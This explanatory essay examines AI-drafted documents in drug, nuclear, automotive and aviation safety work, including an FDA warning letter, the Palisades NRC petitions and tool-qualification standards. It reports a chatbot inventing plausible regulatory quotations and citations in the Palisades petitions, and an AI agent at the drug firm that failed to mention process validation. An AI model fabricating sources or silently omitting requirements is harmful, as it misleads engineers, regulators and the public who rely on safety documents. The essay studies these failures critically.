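### Unreviewed documents and a missing step

The FDA cites two rules here, for two different mistakes.

Using the documents without review violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a drug firm's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a product's identity, strength, quality or purity. The rule applies regardless of who or what wrote the draft, and *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2026) notes that the FDA needed no special rule on AI to find a violation. The FDA told Purolea that a firm using AI to write such documents must check that they are accurate and comply with good manufacturing practice.

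Purolea also broke 21 CFR 211.100, because it had distributed its products without process validation. Drug makers, unlike systems engineers, use "validation" to mean showing with data that the process, on the firm's own equipment, reliably gives a product that meets its specification. To validate a mixing step, a firm might take samples from the top, middle and bottom of the tank over several batches. When the investigators raised the missing validation, the owner replied that the firm had not known about the requirement. According to the FDA's letter, which addresses the owner as "you", the reason was that the AI agent "never told you it was required".

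Reading the drafts line by line might not have revealed that validation was missing. If the agent had written 30 correct procedures for weighing, mixing, filling and cleaning, a reviewer could have checked every sentence and approved them all, and the firm would still have sold a product from an unvalidated process. Hubmayr makes the same point about clean, professional-looking procedures in *What You're Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*. Even a reviewer with the regulation open might have missed the gap, because 211.100 calls for procedures "designed to assure" quality and doesn't use the word "validation". The reviewer would have needed to know how the FDA interprets "designed to assure", or to have a list of a drug maker's duties that did not come from the agent.

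The letter also leaves room for a simpler explanation, because the FDA reports the owner's reply but not what the owner had asked the agent or what the documents contained. Perhaps nobody asked what a drug maker must do before selling a product. Process validation is so prominent in the FDA's public guidance that a general-purpose model would probably mention it in answer to that question. Or perhaps one of the drafts did mention it and nobody read that page, in which case an ordinary reading would have been enough to find it.

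### The FDA's condition for starting again

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI to help with manufacturing rules, the FDA requires an authorised person in its quality unit to check and approve everything an AI agent produces or recommends. This covers advice as well as finished documents, so if an employee asks an agent whether a batch with a slightly high reading is fit for sale, the quality unit has to approve the answer.

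However, a reviewer who had never heard of process validation could approve every document and repeat the original mistake. The letter addresses this problem better where the FDA advises the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation before it seeks to settle the case. An auditor who starts from the rules rather than the firm's documents checks the operation against a list of requirements that the AI did not write.

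An article in Pharmaceutical Technology recommends a similar order of work. The firm collects its approved sources before the AI drafts anything. A subject expert then checks the draft against those sources and against what the factory actually does, and the quality unit approves it as it would any other document. The firm keeps the sources and the evidence of the review. One of the article's two writers runs a vendor in this field, but the advice is ordinary document control. These steps would have caught a procedure that didn't match Purolea's equipment, but they would have caught the missing validation only if the collected sources covered validation or the expert knew about it.

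### How much the case can prove

In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), an attorney argues that the FDA objects only to the lack of review, not to AI drafting. This reading fits the FDA's letter. The attorney also calls the AI-written documents "completely inaccurate", which doesn't fit the letter because the FDA names no particular error in any of them.

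The specifications may have been better than the firm's practice. Purolea released its products without testing them for microbes. It also relied on suppliers' certificates instead of testing its ingredients, some of which were at risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. The FDA doesn't report whether the AI-written documents left out these tests or required them and the firm ignored them.

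The investigators also saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. The firm released products without reviewing their batch records and sold unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes. An article in Quality Digest concludes that Purolea had no working quality unit and that all the AI problems in the letter follow from that. This explanation of the cause is convincing, since a firm in that state could have copied its procedures from the internet with much the same result. But the FDA listed the failure to review AI-written documents as a separate violation, which an otherwise well-run factory could also commit.

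The case is good evidence of how the FDA interprets its rules, but weak evidence of how AI drafts affect safety, because the FDA's letter doesn't report that the AI-written documents harmed a patient. Purolea made homeopathic drugs, not engineered systems, and the two rules it broke apply to drug manufacture. Makers of aircraft, reactors and devices have their own review duties.

### Invented requirements at a nuclear plant

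In power generation, the nearest documented case concerns the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan. Its owner, Holtec, had asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for one more operating cycle to finish changes to the plant's fire protection. The AI user was a petitioner without a lawyer who opposed the request. The petitioner filed 185 pages of objections 12 days after the public notice, and later filed a 428-page version on behalf of 13 people. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2025) reports what three administrative judges found when they looked up the sources.

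Both petitions contained a chatbot's closing offer, beginning "Let me know if you'd like this section formatted for insertion". The judges thought it reasonable to assume that a generative AI tool had invented some or all of the false citations. They didn't try to prove it, because the person who signs a petition is responsible for it either way.

Many of the quotations supposedly came from NUREG-0737, the NRC's 1980 document on the changes it required after the Three Mile Island accident. The most frequent one was made up, but it read like a genuine safety requirement. It stated that owners of pressurised water reactors "shall" provide a path to vent trapped gas from the reactor vessel, with "adequate flow capacity" and remote operation from the control room. Apart from the vague "adequate", it would pass most of the tests for a well-written requirement.

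| What the petitions cited | Claimed source | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| The gas vent requirement | NUREG-0737, two different sections | No such sentence; "flow capacity" appears nowhere in the document |
| A statement on cooling after an accident without outside power | Section 3.3.1, apparently of NUREG-0737 | No such section |
| A requirement for shutdown controls in a separate fire area | The NRC's fire protection regulation | Not in the cited section |
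| A 2023 fire protection report | A number in the NRC's document database | No document with that number |
| A rule on changing a plant's analytical methods | A 2001 NRC decision | The words "analytical" and "methods" do not appear in it |

The real NUREG-0737 contains the phrase "remotely operated" in one of the two sections that the petitions cited for the vent requirement. The invented sentence may be a distorted version of a real requirement, which would make the invention harder to spot for an engineer who partly remembers the original.

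The judges spent "myriad hours" searching the documents for one phrase after another. A program could do this in seconds, because it only has to check whether a quotation occurs in the cited document. This check is much stricter than the similarity measure in the reactor safety report, which would probably have passed DOME's wrong leak rate. But it wouldn't catch outdated sources. The petitions also relied on an older NRC document that NUREG-0737 had replaced, and an exact quotation from the older document would pass.

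In August 2025 the judges had warned everyone involved that they would treat a signature as a promise that the signer had checked the sources, whether or not they had used AI. In December they gave the petitioner a formal warning, a mild sanction, partly because it was a first offence. By then the petitioners had asked to withdraw, and the NRC had granted Holtec's request. No one had used the invented requirements in a design, so the harm was the time people spent checking them.

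### Devices and aircraft

No comparable public case seems to exist for medical devices or aviation. For devices there are general complaints, such as Hardian Health's *Can you use Gen AI to create your regulatory documentation?* The consultancy describes AI-written files with made-up standards, false references and processes unrelated to the manufacturer's work. Such files would be the device version of the Palisades petitions, but the description is an opinion and isn't tied to any particular file.

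Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reports a hypothetical case that an audience member raised at a conference in May 2026. A manufacturer uses AI to write the documents for a device's approval in Europe. They contain an error, the notified body (the organisation that assesses the device) misses it, and the device causes harm. The panel agreed that the manufacturer is responsible for the accuracy of its documents. One panellist, a lawyer, had noticed that notified bodies' auditors were starting to use AI, because their questions became more polished and more numerous. Assessors who use AI could miss some of the same errors as the AI that wrote the documents. A panellist from TÜV SÜD, a large notified body, insisted that assessors must base decisions on the documents and not on an AI's summary.

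For aviation, the best evidence is about how common unrecorded AI use may be. *AI Considerations* (Ray, 2025), a set of slides from New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority, cites a PwC survey in which about 67% of engineers reported using AI tools informally in design or analysis. If that figure held for every team and colleagues' habits were independent, only about one five-person team in 250 would have no such user. Colleagues do influence each other, and the figure includes uses that never reach a safety document, but many safety documents probably still have at least one contributor who uses AI without a record of it.

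### Why other cases may stay hidden

The AI use in both known cases came to light because Purolea's owner told the inspectors about it and the Palisades petitioner left a chatbot's sentence in the text. More careful users would leave no such sign, so the public cases are likely to be the crudest. Readers can't tell from a plausible wrong number, like DOME's leak limit, whether a person or a model wrote it.

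Regulators also tend to describe what is wrong with a document, not how someone produced it. In a June 2026 notice, the FDA reported an increase in unreliable test data from outside laboratories, which had prevented it from authorising some medical devices. The passages in Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) cover the data and the laboratories but not any software used to write the reports, so a reader could not tell from them whether AI was involved.

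Omissions are the hardest to trace because they may do no harm for years. Manufacturers also keep most of their exchanges with assessors confidential. The best-documented case comes from a drug maker, partly because the FDA publishes many of its warning letters.

There may also be few cases to find. Unlike Purolea, aircraft and reactor projects have independent reviewers, who may catch most bad drafts before anyone files them. The public record doesn't show whether reviewers are catching the errors or missing them.

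Ray recommends that design organisations record which AI tool and version they used, who ran it and why, and who reviewed and signed off the output. Ray also warns of a culture in which "The tool suggested it" becomes a reason for a decision. Purolea's owner gave the opposite excuse, that the tool had not suggested it. If an investigator found a missing requirement after an accident, such a record could at least show whether the engineers had started from a model's list.

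## When standards let a tool's output go unchecked

Engineers already use some tools without checking all their output. A program can turn a design model into source code for a flight computer, and nobody has to read that code line by line if the project has shown that the program translates correctly. This is called tool qualification. The wording differs between the standards for aircraft, cars and industrial control systems, but in all of them the need for qualification depends on what an error in the tool could cause and whether somebody would catch it.

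### The rule in three standards

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires a tool to be qualified when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output as the standard otherwise requires. Its companion, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool at five levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. For Level A software, a tool that could put an error into the product, such as a code generator, needs TQL-1. A checking tool that could only miss an error needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the project also uses its results to skip other work. At TQL-5, the project mainly documents what it needs the tool to do and tests that the tool does it. TQL-1 also requires evidence of how the maker built the tool, about as strict as that required for Level A flight software.

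In *When Tools Become Safety Risks* (2026), Lampka of the chip maker NXP explains that under ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, a company has to show that its tools neither introduce dangerous errors nor fail to detect them. Tudoor, a vendor of safety software, summarises the process as classifying the tool and then qualifying it if its class requires this. The class depends on two ratings, tool impact (TI) and tool error detection (TD).

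| | TD1: high confidence that someone or something catches the error | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: an error can't affect safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: an error can affect safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL stands for tool confidence level. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification.

Part 3 of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts software tools into three classes. The output of a T3 tool, such as a compiler, contributes directly or indirectly to the running program. A T2 tool, such as test software, can miss a fault but can't create one. A T1 tool can do neither, and the standard's examples include text editors and requirements tools that don't generate code. These examples date from long before language models could draft requirements. A model that writes a requirement contributes indirectly to the program, because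 programmers implement the requirement, so the T3 definition fits it better. A company that followed the example of requirements tools would class the model as T1.

### One requirement under three kinds of review

Suppose the hazard analysis for an electric car allows 200 milliseconds to stop unrequested drive force. A language model drafts 300 requirements, including this one:

*If the delivered torque exceeds the requested torque by more than 50 Nm, the motor controller shall cut the drive within 500 milliseconds.*

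Under full review, an engineer opens the hazard analysis, finds 200 and corrects the number. The model's error could have affected safety (TI2), but the review was very likely to catch it (TD1), so the model stays at TCL1 and needs no qualification. DO-178C would not require qualification either, because someone verified the output.

If the engineer instead reads a random sample of 30 of the 300 requirements, there is a 90% chance that the torque requirement is not in it. If six of the 300 are wrong, the chance of missing all six is about 53%. A clean sample doesn't prove much, since one sample in 20 would be clean even if 27 of the 300 were wrong. Detection is then rated TD2 at best. In aviation, the required reviews cover every requirement, so sampling reduces a required activity and the project would have to qualify the model.

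Without a review, only later work could catch the error. Later tests are a good safeguard against a faulty compiler because they compare the program with its requirements, but here the error is in the requirement itself. The tester takes the 500-millisecond pass limit from that requirement, so a car that cuts the drive after 400 would pass. Unless someone checks the time against the hazard analysis again, detection is TD3 and the model is at TCL3.

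If the engineer checks all 300 requirements but stops searching for hazards because the list looks complete, the model has still replaced the search, and the check doesn't cover any requirements missing from the list.

### From assistant to unqualified tool

A company usually classifies a tool near the start of a project, based on the review it plans to do. It might plan ten minutes for each of 300 requirements, or 50 hours in all. If the next release has 2,000 requirements and the schedule still has 50 hours, each gets 90 seconds, slightly more than the 77 seconds available at the French fuel plant. The same model is still rated TCL1, but each requirement gets much less of the review that justified the rating. This can happen without anyone deciding it, because each cut in reading time is small and the drafts usually look fine.

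The chip maker Nvidia has tried to prevent this by starting with a tool that reviews requirements but can't edit them. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) describe it in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*. The tool checks whether the software requirements people write for Nvidia's car operating system are correct, complete, consistent and well broken down. Only one of its eight processing stages depends mainly on language models. Di Miscio and Saracino rate the tool TI2 and TD1 and expect TCL1, on condition that nobody uses its findings as the sole evidence that requirements are adequate. They also tune it to raise too many alarms rather than too few. Language models would generate requirements only once the reviewing tool has become reliable. That tool would then check the drafts, and people would oversee both the drafting and the checking.

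They argue that people can't compare thousands of documents with one another, because that means tens of millions of pairs and tens of thousands of working days. With 5,000 documents there are about 12.5 million pairs, which would take 26,000 eight-hour days at one minute each. This argument is hard to reconcile with the tool's TD1 rating, which relies partly on human review. If nobody would ever have compared a pair, a conflict the tool misses there leaves the project no worse off. But missed conflicts can do harm if engineers read less because the tool found nothing.

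### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Charrier of Wind River, which makes operating systems for aircraft, doubts that an AI tool can earn certification credit without human involvement. In *AI-Based Tooling* (2026), Charrier argues that because qualification assumes a predictable tool and a model's results are probabilistic, a person has to stay involved until the standard changes.

Variation in output is the easiest problem to reduce. An engineer can fix the model's version, temperature and random seed. Tetteh and colleagues found their hazard analyses stable under such settings with models from five vendors. An earlier experiment without them had shown a jump in performance, which disappeared when they repeated it with fixed settings. Even with fixed settings, a model can make the same mistake in every run.

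Updates are harder to deal with because a project qualifies one version of a tool for one use, and a new version requires at least an assessment of what changed. Suppliers replace their hosted models every few months or years, while an aircraft programme can last for decades. A company can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but that model ages as better ones come out. The prompt, retrieval settings and document library are also part of the version. At Idaho, raising the relevance threshold was enough to remove the wind and snow loads from a draft.

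Finally, nobody can fully test a drafting model for correctness. A tester can compare a code generator's output with the design model, because the code must compute what the design model defines. The instruction "Propose the requirements that this system needs" provides no such specification to test against. Charrier also asks whether anyone can estimate how many false alarms and misses to expect. To show with 95% confidence that a model gets fewer than one requirement in 1,000 wrong, a tester would have to check about 3,000 in a row without finding an error, and the result would apply only to similar systems. Even *SAFARI*, which has about that many events, covers only one malfunction.

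At TQL-1, the evidence must also connect the tool's requirements to its design and code. This is an obstacle for a language model because its behaviour comes mostly from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can say which of them implement a given requirement. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, considers qualification under DO-330 infeasible for language models at present. Seres says the alternative is full traceability and a record of every review.

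### Qualifying the work around the model

Siddique proposes qualifying the whole workflow rather than the model alone, including the people, the order of their work and the time they have. Siddique argues that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 address whether a tool's output is correct but not how that output changes an engineer's thinking. A TD1 rating, for example, is based on the assumption that an engineer who has read the draft finds errors as well as one who hasn't. Siddique's formulas, whatever their numerical faults, describe why that assumption may be false.

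Siddique divides competence in safety work into five parts: knowledge of the domain, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of the context, and judgment. Retrieving documents can help a model with the first two. The others, on this account, come from years of making predictions and seeing the consequences, so more documents don't supply them. The same model could then be acceptable for cross-checking clauses of a standard but not for writing the first draft of a hazard list, and a single class for the whole tool doesn't reflect this difference.

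It is less clear what evidence would qualify a workflow. A company could test the people and the model together, for instance on a draft with some hazards deleted. But staff change, and people who know they are being tested probably read more carefully than they do under a deadline. A workflow that did well in one team may also fail in another, whereas at least some of the evidence for a qualified code generator can carry over to the next project. I think Siddique proposes the right evidence, but it would cost more to collect and go out of date sooner.

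Tetteh and colleagues take the opposite route and constrain the tool. They applied STPA to the class of AI-assisted safety tools. In their analysis the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer are all controllers that can act unsafely. The hazards they found include a request to the model that nobody logs, two documents that silently come from different model versions, and a report that goes out by email with errors unresolved. Each hazard led to a constraint, which they built into their tool:

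- Every request to the model adds a line to a log, with the time, model, settings and a digital fingerprint of the prompt and the answer.
- Every run produces a record of the model version, the system description and the instructions, so that a later change is detectable.
- The tool won't produce a PDF or send an email while its checks show errors, unless the engineer enters a reason, which goes into the record.

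These measures would have helped at Purolea, where outsiders can't tell which model wrote the documents, but they have gaps. By default, the log stores only fingerprints of the text, to protect confidential data. An investigator could confirm that a saved prompt was the one the engineer used, but could not recover a prompt that nobody saved. The tool also writes a plain-text version of every failing analysis so that the engineer can repair it, and nothing prevents someone from pasting that version into a project document. Most importantly, the log doesn't show how carefully anyone read what the model proposed.

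The instructions that Tetteh and colleagues give the model seem to change its behaviour. On 20 adversarial test prompts, they raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made no significant difference. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) also applied STPA to the use of language models in safety work. They recommend validation practices and training for engineers, and call for tests of whether these work in practice. The trial with physicians in Pakistan suggests that training alone is unlikely to be enough.

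The international series ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI, covers both AI used inside safety functions and AI used to design, develop and verify them, according to BSI, the British standards organisation. Annex C of part 1 deals with classifying and qualifying AI-based tools. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety systems, still listed the document as a draft in June 2026. Siddique regards the annex as useful but incomplete because it does not address how a model's output narrows the reviewer's thinking.

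### The SAE and NASA papers

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), presented in April at the SAE congress for automotive engineers, is the more favourable of two papers that weigh the benefits of language models against the risks for safety engineering as a whole. It sorts uses of a model by how much the model does alone, how much damage a mistake could do, and how easily people can inspect the result. The last two criteria are close to tool impact and error detection in ISO 26262, and the paper adds the first. People can easily check the wording of a drafted requirement, but they can't easily spot requirements missing from the draft, so the same tool can score both well and badly on ease of inspection.

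Thomas and Wagner expect substantial benefits from language models as support tools, but call them a significant source of development risk when used without safeguards. They also warn against both relying on a model too much and rejecting it without good reason. Both errors occurred in the medical trials.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), of NASA's Langley Research Center, are much more doubtful in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They studied assurance arguments, which are structured cases that a system is acceptably safe and draw on the safety requirements and the evidence that the product meets them. They found 14 works that proposed using language models to write parts of an argument, translate it into formal notation, or look for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim in it might fail. Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the idea works.

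Graydon and Lehman found these studies weak. Some asked a model questions about notation that online manuals answer. Others tested whether a model could reproduce an argument that people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and the researchers reported that it completely identified more than half. But the examples came from papers published before the models' training data was collected, so a model could have been repeating its training data. The examples were also small academic cases, which lack much of what a real aircraft certification needs. Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody had shown an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any field.

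Their second objection is that writing takes less effort than thinking, and a model can automate only the writing. A person still has to supervise the model, which is a different task from writing, and nobody knows how well people do it. Automation could also make the necessary thinking harder and tempt people to cut it short. They also ask what a model should be compared with. If it has learned patterns of good arguments or common defeaters, engineers might do as well with a printed list of those patterns. The crude hand-written rules in *SAFARI* often beat the models on severity, which is a reason to take this alternative seriously.

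Newer studies partly address the doubts about evidence by using unpublished industrial data and far better models. But researchers have yet to run the requested experiments on human supervision with safety engineers.

Others at the same meeting of certification specialists in Annapolis in May 2025 were more hopeful. A presentation to the Software Certification Consortium (2025) argued that language models make it possible to analyse informal arguments, which are often long and full of mistakes, with little effort. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, expects that engineers, who must now justify using AI, may later have to justify not using it. It is fair to compare AI with people who struggle at the same task, but the comparison needs the measurement that Graydon and Lehman say is missing.

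*Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development* (Kirilenko, 2025) is an industry reply published in August by Parasoft, a company that sells testing tools. Kirilenko agrees that a qualified person must build and sign the argument, but considers the time savings "very real". In the only example with figures, a model condenses a 50,000-line analysis report into ten patterns of defects in 45 seconds, not counting the time to check them. Kirilenko does advise companies to count that time, since ten hours of oversight would cancel out ten hours saved.

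### What regulators had said by late 2026

Aviation and nuclear regulators have written far more about AI inside aircraft and reactors than about AI that helps write the documents for them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) released a new draft of its AI guidance in June 2026, and the industry planned to publish a standard for AI in aeronautical systems, ED-324/ARP6983, at the end of the year. Such rules cover, for example, whether the training data represent the conditions in which a system will operate, but not how a company should treat a requirement that a chatbot drafted for an ordinary valve.

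EASA has the clearest position on that second question. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. An engineer who prompts the model, edits its draft and then approves it alone may not count as independent. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This extends the DO-178C principle to any approved organisation. The paper describes an approach and is not binding. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

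The US Federal Aviation Administration has said less. In its AI roadmap, as Graydon and Lehman quote it, the agency notes that AI applications can also generate the documents that support certification, but sets no conditions for doing so. Its notice *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applies only to its own employees and contractors, and was due to expire in March 2026. The consultancy JDA Solutions finds no FAA rule or advisory circular for judging an AI-based aircraft design. It expects the agency to treat AI output as design data that must meet the existing safety rules, not as a substitute for engineering judgment. This is a consultant's reading, but nothing in the FAA's published material contradicts it.

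In the nuclear industry, the NRC has examined its own rules. Nuclear Engineering International describes a study for the agency that found possible gaps in 71 of its regulatory guides. One group of gaps concerns language models that write radiation safety reports, where the guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks. Most of the regulations, though, require that somebody complete an action without specifying that a person must do it. The NRC concluded that its framework is generally sufficient for AI, with some guidance to clarify. (Under an executive order of September 2026, its website now uses the term "super intelligence" for all AI.)

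These conclusions don't bar an applicant from drafting with a model, and the safeguard is the applicant's responsibility for the result. US federal regulations (eCFR) require the applicant or an authorised officer to sign a licence application for a commercial nuclear plant under oath or affirmation. The oath doesn't require the officer to know which sections a model drafted. Nuclear News reports that the Department of Energy and its partners want a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing, and that the department intends to let AI write drafts while experts shift to refining and reviewing them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants to ban AI from nuclear permitting because it expects AI to cause more mistakes.

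In September 2024, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and its American and Canadian counterparts published principles for the safe use of AI systems at nuclear facilities. The British office doesn't seem to have issued a separate position on safety documents that a model has drafted.
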